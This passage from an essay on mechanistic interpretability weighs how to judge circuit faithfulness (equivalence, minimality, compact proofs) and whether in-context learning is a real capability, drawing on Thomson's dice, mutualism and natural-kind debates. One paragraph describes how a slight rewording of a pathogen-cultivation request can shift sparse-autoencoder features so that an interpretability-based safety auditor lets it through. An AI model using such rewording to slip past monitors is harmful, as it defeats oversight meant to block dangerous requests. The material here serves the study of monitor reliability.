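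A circuit that passed all three tests would be close to what people usually mean by "the mechanism", but the tests can wrongly fail a circuit or wrongly pass one. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much, so it would fail a circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt and pass one that scored 3 above it on half the prompts and 3 below on the rest. The independence test can pass a circuit that the model doesn't need. If the rest of the network could still solve every prompt by the same margin, its score would never vary, so it would be unrelated to the model's score.

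Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no problem, and passing is easier with less data. The induction test used 40 passages. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real problem.

The minimality test can miss redundant parts because it removes only one edge at a time. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) show this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* with a toy network that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network combines several parts by XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of the parts are 1, and the correct output is always x₂. One circuit has three parts, one holding x₂ and two holding x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit is correct. Removing any one part makes the output wrong for some inputs, so the circuit passes the test, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves x₂, which is also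 correct. Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish four grades of minimality, from circuits with at least one indispensable part to circuits that are the smallest possible.

### Better than chance

A weaker standard is that a circuit must be more faithful than random circuits. Shi and colleagues built random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until they reached a given size. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and Python circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30%. So although most of these circuits fail the ideal tests, their faithfulness isn't due to chance.

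They also compared the damage from removing each circuit with that from removing random edges. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing the same number of edges from outside it, but removing the Python circuit did no more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the whole model. In GPT-2 small, corrupting the whole network did less damage than corrupting either of its two circuits alone. This result disappeared when they set the removed activations to zero, and they conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

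*MechRL* (2026) compares the discovered circuit with a random one of the same size. It also checks whether ablating the discovered circuit makes the behavior collapse and whether that circuit contains the components people had already identified. The last check doesn't work for a capability that nobody has explained yet.

Beating a random circuit of equal size is useful evidence for the existence claim but a very weak standard for whether the circuit explains enough. A random 1% of a network's edges will usually recover almost nothing, so a circuit of that size that recovered 10% of the behavior could pass easily.

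### Proofs of performance

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an understanding of how a model works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. The approach comes from formal verification, where engineers prove that a system meets a specification instead of testing it on samples. Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

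The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, and it copies the numbers it attends to.

Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. Understanding the network makes a shorter proof possible. Gross and colleagues showed that, because of how these networks combine their inputs, a network that is right on certain simpler sequences must also be right on the original sequence. The simpler sequences contain only the largest number, the final number and at most one other, and checking only these takes far less computation. Even shorter proofs use the fact that the head's attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number.

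A proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation, since it gives the unexplained parts the values that hurt accuracy most. Shorter proofs therefore tend to give looser bounds:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | About 34 million | 95.3% |
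| Also use the head's preference for larger numbers | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic shortcut | About 2 million | 34.9% |

A good explanation should allow a short proof of a tight bound, so this standard rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. The proof also covers every possible input, unlike a test on sampled prompts.

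The bound can still undervalue a correct explanation. The last two rows of the table differ only in how one sum is rewritten, and that change doubles the proved accuracy, so the result depends partly on the skill of the person writing the proof. Small errors also accumulate. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the total possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless.

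This is the main obstacle to using compact proofs on language models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to derive such a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. In a model with 33 million parameters, the method gave informative bounds for single feed-forward layers but not for the whole model. A standard that required a compact proof would currently reject every explanation of a capability as broad as in-context learning.

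Hadad and colleagues offer a more local guarantee, certifying that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the model's for every input in a continuous region around an example. They tested their method on small image-recognition networks, where circuits chosen by ordinary sampling could stop matching the model after tiny changes to the input.

### Matching the steps as well as the answer

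A bound on accuracy concerns the model's answers, and a circuit can reach the same answers through different intermediate steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioral faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. Most of the percentages that researchers report for circuits measure behavioral faithfulness.

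*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) turns the second idea into axioms that require a description to approximate what the network computes at each stage, in a way that lets the stages fit together. One of its test cases is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. For example, "(A or B) and (B or not C)" can be true, because it is true whenever B is. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables. A network could try all 32 combinations of true and false, or it could look for clauses that contradict one another. Both methods always give the right answer, so only a test of the intermediate steps can tell them apart.

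Meeting this standard would show much more than a faithfulness score does, but someone has to propose the steps first. Because the match is approximate, someone also has to decide how much error to allow at each step, which brings back the problem of choosing a pass mark.

### Criteria from philosophy

In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed mutual manipulability as a test of which parts belong to a mechanism. A part belongs if changing it changes the behavior, and if starting or stopping the behavior changes what the part does. Neuroscientists test the first condition when they damage or stimulate a brain area, and the second when they record from it while someone performs a task. In a language model, researchers can test the first by ablating an attention head, and the second by comparing the head's activity on prompts that do and don't call for the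 behavior.

Induction heads pass the mutual manipulability test for repeated text, since ablating them harms the model's predictions and repeating a sequence makes them attend to earlier tokens. But the test can wrongly include parts, such as a head that tracks line breaks when worked examples come on separate lines. It can also wrongly exclude parts, such as a name mover head when other heads compensate for its loss. The test also classifies parts as inside or outside the mechanism without specifying how much of the behavior the included parts must explain.

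In their 2010 paper *Dissecting Explanatory Power*, the philosophers Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski treat explanatory power as varying by degree along five dimensions rather than on a single scale: how much the background conditions can change before the explanation fails, how precisely it specifies what it explains, how factually accurate it is, how well it connects with other knowledge, and how easily people can grasp it.

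These dimensions can conflict. For example, Zhang and colleagues' enlarged indirect-object circuit is more accurate than the original 26 heads but harder to grasp. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski's account describes this trade-off well but doesn't determine which circuit is the better explanation overall.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask which of two competing explanations to prefer. Two studies of networks trained on the same algebraic task motivated the question by giving seemingly valid but incompatible accounts of the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science, including accuracy, simplicity, success on new data, and the ability to explain many observations together. Another virtue is being hard to vary, which means that no small edit would make the explanation fit the data better without also making it more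 complicated.

They find that circuits are usually accurate and testable but do little to explain related tasks together, and that compact proofs take more of the virtues into account. This comparison helps rank explanations, but a poor explanation can still rank first if the alternative is worse. Their preference for unifying explanations also needs care when studying capabilities, where the question is often whether one mechanism or several are at work.

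### What the explanation is for

None of these arguments supports a particular percentage, but what the explanation will be used for sometimes does. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts a model's answers on 99% of the prompts someone cares about, and nobody knows how the model answers the other 1%. An estimate of the model's average accuracy on those prompts can then be wrong by at most one percentage point, which is good enough for most uses.

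Suppose someone will accept a dangerous behavior on at most one prompt in a million. If an explanation covers 99% of prompts, the behavior could still occur on all of the other 1%. The explanation therefore guarantees only that the rate is at most one in 100, which is 10,000 times too high. It would need to cover all but a millionth of the prompts, or there would have to be some other reason to think the rest are safe.

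When coverage is the share of prompts a mechanism handles, the required coverage is 100% minus the error one can tolerate. This calculation doesn't work for a faithfulness of 80%, which isn't a share of prompts.

Testing can't easily rule out rare behaviors that an explanation misses. To show with 95% confidence that a behavior occurs on fewer than one prompt in a million, a tester must run about three million random prompts without seeing it once. That result applies only to prompts like the ones in the sample, and an attacker can choose others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the related point that a circuit that explains average behavior may miss a pathway that is active only on adversarial or unusual prompts.

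In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) describe how this could mislead a safety auditor. The auditor reads the features of an interpretable replacement, such as a sparse autoencoder, to decide whether to block a request. When the request is about cultivating a pathogen, the most active features are about pathogens. After a slight rewording, the most active features are about workplace culture, so the auditor would let the request through.

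One study tested autoencoders and transcoders for five open models. When one word was replaced with a synonym, only about 8 to 16 of the 20 most active features stayed the same in the worst-affected layer, depending on the model. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 2 to 11 stayed the same. The autoencoders and transcoders aren't the only cause, because GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the single-word substitutions. Still, an autoencoder or transcoder that fits well on ordinary text can be a poor basis for judging how a model handles unusual requests.

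The same distinction applies to proofs. A proved accuracy of 95.3% is a strong result about the average, but the model could still fail on up to 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst-case assumptions with estimates of the typical case, which could make bounds possible for larger models. Those estimates would suit someone predicting average scores, but they would remove the guarantee that makes a proof valuable to someone worried about rare failures.

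A researcher might be able to rule out a danger even if most of the model remained unexplained. If they could show that the dangerous behavior depends on a particular component, and that nothing else in the network could take over its function, disabling that component might be enough. The second claim would be hard to establish because networks often compensate for disabled components, which is known as self-repair.

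If the threshold depends on the purpose of the explanation, researchers could choose a purpose after seeing the score. They can avoid this by stating the purpose and the tolerable error before they start, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* recommends for numerical thresholds.

Whether a capability is real doesn't vary from person to person, but the threshold for a sufficient explanation can, because it applies to the decision to rely on that explanation. Two people can agree that function-vector heads produce much of a model's few-shot accuracy, and one can reasonably use that finding to predict test scores while the other declines to use it to certify that the model is safe.

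## Whether a real capability needs a single mechanism

Suppose that ablating a group of attention heads removes 40% of the improvement a language model gets from worked examples, while ablating the same number of random heads removes almost none. People could agree on that result and still disagree about whether in-context learning is a real ability, because they differ on what makes an ability real. Some think it needs a single mechanism. Others would divide it into separate abilities, one for each mechanism, or would accept several mechanisms that reliably occur together. Still others think it only has to be useful for prediction. Psychologists and philosophers have had versions of this argument for over a century, mostly about intelligence, memory and mental illness.

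### One attribute, one cause

On Borsboom's causal account, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and causes the scores. If two unrelated mechanisms are both good candidates for the attribute, it seems to follow that the test measures a mixture of two attributes.

The best argument for this view is that a score can mislead when it comes from a mixture of mechanisms. Two models can have the same score for different reasons and then perform differently when conditions change. Şahin and colleagues trained two models, one with a reward for copying and one without. The models did about equally well on ordinary few-shot prompts, but the one trained without the reward did clearly better when the examples never contained the right answer. Anyone who took the ordinary score as a measurement of a single ability would have expected the two to perform about equally there too.

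Someone who holds this view can't interpret the 40% without knowing what produces the other 60%. If other parts of the same mechanism produce it, the heads are part of one attribute. If an unrelated mechanism produces it, "in-context learning" names two attributes.

The obvious objection to requiring a single mechanism is that nothing in a neural network has a single cause if one looks closely enough. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, an average token depended on 205 pieces of the weights. A defender of the requirement can reply that many parts make one cause if they work as a unit. In *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, Craver (2004) imagines two components that are both necessary for some behavior and do nothing intelligible alone, and suggests that we might then have no reason to see two behaviors. A previous-token head and the induction head that depends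 on it nearly fit this description. The reply works less well for arithmetic in Llama3-8B, where many simple rules each push separately toward the right answer.

### Thomson's dice

A researcher can look for a single cause of an ability in the pattern of test scores, as the psychologist Charles Spearman did in the early twentieth century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he argued that a single general factor, later called *g*, contributes to all of them. If each score is the sum of the general factor and something specific to that test, the correlation between two tests is the product of their correlations with the factor. For example, tests that correlate 0.8 and 0.5 with the factor correlate 0.4 with each other. The columns in a table of correlations are then proportional to one another, a pattern Spearman called a hierarchy and treated as proof of the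 factor.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that the pattern proves much less. A small version of his argument needs four tests, where a person's score on each test is the total of three dice. The dice could contribute to the tests in two ways:

- **One common die.** The person throws nine dice. One counts toward all four tests, and each test also has two dice of its own.
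- **Six shared dice.** The person throws six dice. Each counts toward exactly two tests, so there is one die for every pair of tests.

Thomson's formula for the correlation between two tests is the number of dice they share divided by √(m × n), where m and n are the number of dice in each test. In both versions, each test has three dice and shares one with each other test, so every correlation is 1/√(3 × 3), or 1/3. Someone with only the table of correlations couldn't tell the two versions apart. But the common die accounts for two-thirds of the variance in people's total scores, while each of the six shared dice accounts for at most a sixth.

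Thomson's own version had ten tests and 145 dice, of which 109 counted toward one test each and 36 counted toward between two and five. He and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and then applied Spearman's criterion, on which a value close to 1 indicated a general factor. The columns that qualified for the criterion averaged 1.04. The correlations expected from his arrangement differed from those of a perfect hierarchy by an average of 0.016, and he estimated that it would take more than a thousand boys to detect the difference.

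Thomson conceded that he had chosen the arrangement to get this result. He argued that Spearman's criterion would accept it, so passing the criterion couldn't prove that a general factor exists. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction.

He later replaced the hand-made arrangement with random sampling. Each test draws on a random share of a large number of small mental elements, which he called bonds. If two tests draw on shares p₁ and p₂, their expected correlation is √(p₁p₂). Tests that draw on 64% and 25% of the bonds would have an expected correlation of 0.40, the same as in the example with a general factor.

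Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that any bond in this model can help with any test, so the bonds are just general ability cut into pieces. This is a good objection to the sampling version, but it doesn't apply to the six shared dice, because none of them helps with more than two tests. The dice do need a special arrangement, however.

The same problem affects benchmark scores. If language models' skills consist of many small elements, as the quantization model proposes, tasks that draw on overlapping sets of them could give scores that seem to come from one general ability. The online notebook *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) points out that correlations can't distinguish the two cases, and speculates that the geometry of the scores might. Interpretability researchers can test this more directly than Spearman could, by removing an element. Removing the common die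 would affect all four tests, while removing one of the six shared dice would affect exactly two.

### Splitting a category or dropping it

When researchers find that a capability has separate mechanisms, they often split it into separate categories. Memory is the standard example. To treat the epilepsy of a patient known as H. M., surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. Afterward he could still read, write, learn new skills and remember much of his childhood, but he couldn't retain new memories of facts and events. Researchers concluded from his case and from animal studies that memory for facts and events and memory for skills are two different kinds of thing, with different mechanisms.

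The argument for splitting a category is that categories are useful when discoveries about some members hold for the rest. How H. M. learned new skills, for example, would have been a very poor guide to whether he could remember a conversation.

Separate mechanisms aren't always a reason to split a capability, however. Craver points out that damage to one kidney leaves the other working, but both filter blood, so we don't say there are two kinds of filtering. Similarly, a pile of sand with ten sizes of grain has only one mass. He thinks we split an activity only if its mechanisms also differ in their origins and in their circumstances, such as what triggers them and what they contribute to. The two kinds of memory meet these conditions, since people acquire one by encountering facts and the other by practice, and skill learning appeared earlier in evolution.

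By this standard, the eight similar induction heads in Singh and colleagues' small network are like kidneys. Induction heads and function-vector heads are more like the two kinds of memory, because repeated text engages the former, worked examples engage the latter, and the two appeared at different points in training in the Pythia models. The comparison is imperfect because many function-vector heads started out as induction heads.

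Craver also describes an argument that takes splitting too far. A patient known as DF, whose brain was damaged by carbon monoxide, couldn't recognize the shapes of objects by sight but could put a letter through a mail slot without error. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran took cases like this to show that the unified self is an illusion. Craver answers that the self is an entity, like a mouse, and that complex entities nearly always contain many independent mechanisms. This answer wouldn't help someone who wants to treat in-context learning as a single capability, because a capability is something a model does, as remembering is something a person does, rather than an entity.

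For someone who favors splitting, it matters how the 40% is spread across prompts. If the heads produce the entire effect on 40% of prompts and none of it on the others, they fully explain a narrower ability, which deserves its own name. If they produce 40% of the effect on every prompt, there is no narrower set of cases to split off.

The philosopher Edouard Machery went further in his 2009 book *Doing without Concepts*. Psychologists use the word "concept" for a summary of what dogs are typically like, for memories of particular dogs, and for knowledge of why dogs behave as they do. Machery argued that these have too little in common to support general findings about concepts, and that psychologists should stop using the word. He also argued that it leads them to dispute which of the three is the real concept. The dispute over whether induction heads or function-vector heads are the mechanism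 of in-context learning could be a similar mistake.

The case for dropping "in-context learning" is strongest if the term is as broad as Lampinen and colleagues make it, covering both learning from examples and working out what "it" refers to. But a general term can still be useful after researchers divide what it covers into different kinds. Psychologists still talk about memory, and this does little harm as long as nobody uses one kind of memory to predict another.

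A deeper problem with splitting a capability by mechanism is deciding how to count mechanisms. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver (2009) argues that convention partly determines which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins. For example, in the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, the four arithmetic operations share attention heads but rely on partly different neurons. A researcher has good reason to count four mechanisms when trying to fix subtraction errors, but one when studying how the numbers reach the end of the prompt.

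In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about neural networks in general. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge each proposed decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and change what the model does. If they are right, whether in-context learning is one ability or two might also depend on the researcher's purpose.

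That doesn't make the answer arbitrary, because people's interests determine which question they ask but not what the experiment shows. Anyone who asks how a model will do when the right answer isn't among the examples has to treat copying and answering by rule separately, whatever they would prefer.

### Mechanisms that hold together

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a category is real if something makes its properties keep occurring together. That can be several causes, they can be outside the thing itself, and the category's members don't need to share an essence. Members of a species, for example, have many features in common, though some members lack some of them, and causes such as interbreeding and common descent keep the features together. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011) applies a version of this view to mental illness, describing disorders as networks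 of causes that reinforce one another, with typical and marginal cases.

This view fits categories that scientists already rely on. A rule that demanded one cause would throw out species, and probably most diseases.

From this point of view, a mechanism that explains 40% of a capability is unremarkable. Its relation to whatever explains the rest is what matters. Five unrelated mechanisms that together explained 100% would be worse evidence for the capability than one mechanism that explained 40% and supported the others.

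Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that mental abilities help one another grow, a process they call mutualism. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading builds vocabulary. They showed that this interaction during development can alone produce positive correlations among all tests of mental ability, without a general factor.

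The model borrows its equations from ecology. In a simple version with four abilities, each one ends up at:

final level = its own limit + M × (sum of the final levels of the other three)

Suppose the four limits vary independently from person to person by the same amount, and M is 0.118. Raising one limit by 10 points then raises that ability by 10.6 points and each of the others by 1.6. The correlation between any two abilities is 1/3, the same as in both versions of the dice:

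| | One common die | Six shared dice | Abilities that help one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two tests | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Something that all four tests draw on | Yes | No | No |
| Tests harmed by removing one element after growth has stopped | Four if it is the common die, otherwise one | Two | One |

If mutualism is right, *g* summarizes test scores and doesn't cause them. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, conclude that looking for *g* in the brain or the genes would then be useless. Borsboom also proposed the causal account of validity, and the two positions are consistent, because if the scores have no common cause, there is no single attribute for the tests to measure.

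Mutualism also shows how ablations could mislead researchers. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so its abilities no longer affect one another's growth. A researcher who ablated parts of a network that had learned through mutualism would find four unrelated mechanisms and might conclude that the ability was really four separate ones, even though each had helped the others develop. Researchers have to intervene during training to detect that help. Şahin and colleagues did this and found no sign that copying helps a model develop the ability to answer by rule.

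The main worry about Boyd's view is that its standard is too easy to meet. All of a model's skills come from the same training process, so they always share some common cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results seems to be a stand-in for model size. If size is why benchmark scores correlate, the real category may just be "large model".

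A defender of clusters could require not only a common cause but also that, among models of the same size, the parts of an ability be more closely related to one another than to the model's other skills. Researchers could test this by improving one part through extra training and recording which other skills improve.

### Usefulness without a mechanism

Freiesleben argues that words like "reasoning" matter for language models because they help people describe, predict and evaluate what models do, whether or not the words refer to anything inside the models. For example, someone choosing a model to fill in tax forms can check whether a high reasoning score goes with correct forms without first finding a circuit for reasoning.

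A capability label still needs justification. Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used theory of human mental abilities. Researchers would write benchmarks for narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence, combine them into a reasoning score, and check whether the score relates to other abilities as the theory predicts. For example, the score should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. Some studies suggest that language models can do very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, which doesn't fit the theory. Either the benchmarks or the theory could be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

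On this view, a mechanism that explains 40% of in-context learning neither confirms that the ability is real nor counts against it. The mechanism is one more fact connected to the ability, and its value depends on whether it helps predict, for instance, which prompts the model will get wrong.

Thomson's dice are a problem for this position too. The three models in the table give the same correlations but predict different results when someone changes the system. People often change language models by training them further or compressing them, and a score that predicted well before the change may not do so afterward.

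Larger models do better on almost everything, so reasoning and working memory would probably correlate on a leaderboard with small and large models even if they had nothing in common besides improving with size. For the same reason, few abilities would pass a test that required them to be uncorrelated.

Statistical methods can partly address this. *Quantifying construct validity* fits a model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the model predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than methods based on scaling laws did.

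Freiesleben also grants that agreement between theory and scores doesn't meet Borsboom's standard. He replies that any real causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so getting the correlations wrong counts against a theory whether or not one accepts that standard. This is right, but it makes correlations more useful for rejecting claims about capabilities than for confirming them. Someone who cares only about predictions under familiar conditions may not need more than agreement between theory and scores.

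### Why nobody doubts height

Human height seems to show that a trait can be real even if it has thousands of causes, most of them poorly understood. In 2022, Loïc Yengo and colleagues reported that about 12,000 genetic variants explain roughly 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Scientists still treat height as one real trait, despite the number of variants involved and the 60% of variation they leave unexplained.

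The 40% for height describes differences between people in a population, whereas the 40% for the attention heads is the effect of removing them from one model. The height figure would fall to zero if everyone had the same variants, though they would all still have a height. For language models, the equivalent of the height figure would be the share of the variation in few-shot accuracy across many models that comes from differences in those heads.

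People are confident that height is real mainly because they can measure it without knowing about genes. A tape measure and a laser give the same height to within about a centimeter. By contrast, Kapl and colleagues found that the two main measures of in-context learning can move in opposite directions during training.

Genetic studies of psychiatric disorders illustrate the problem of lacking an independent measure. Researchers have replicated many of the findings in new samples, but Reimers, Craver and colleagues write in *The Coherence Problem* that the genes have revealed few if any causal mechanisms, and they ask whether the genes fit into a coherent account at all. In *Gloomy prospects and roller coasters*, Craver, Dozmorov and colleagues distinguish two possible obstacles, which are roughly heterogeneity (different patients have different causes) and complexity (each patient has many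 interacting causes). A mechanism that explains 40% of a capability raises the same question. Different prompts may rely on different mechanisms, or each prompt may rely on many interacting ones.

Height also gives the one-cause view a better answer to the objection that everything has many causes. The genetic variants affect a tape measure's reading only by affecting the length of the body. The causal account requires the attribute to cause the score, but doesn't limit how many things cause the attribute. In a language model, this suggests looking for an internal state through which all the mechanisms act. That state can't be the answer itself, since every route through the network ends at the output.

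Function vectors are a promising candidate for a single mechanism of learning from worked examples. They combine the outputs of many heads into one signal, which was nearly enough by itself in most of the models Yin and Steinhardt tested. They are a much less likely candidate for the token-loss difference, which depends more on induction heads.
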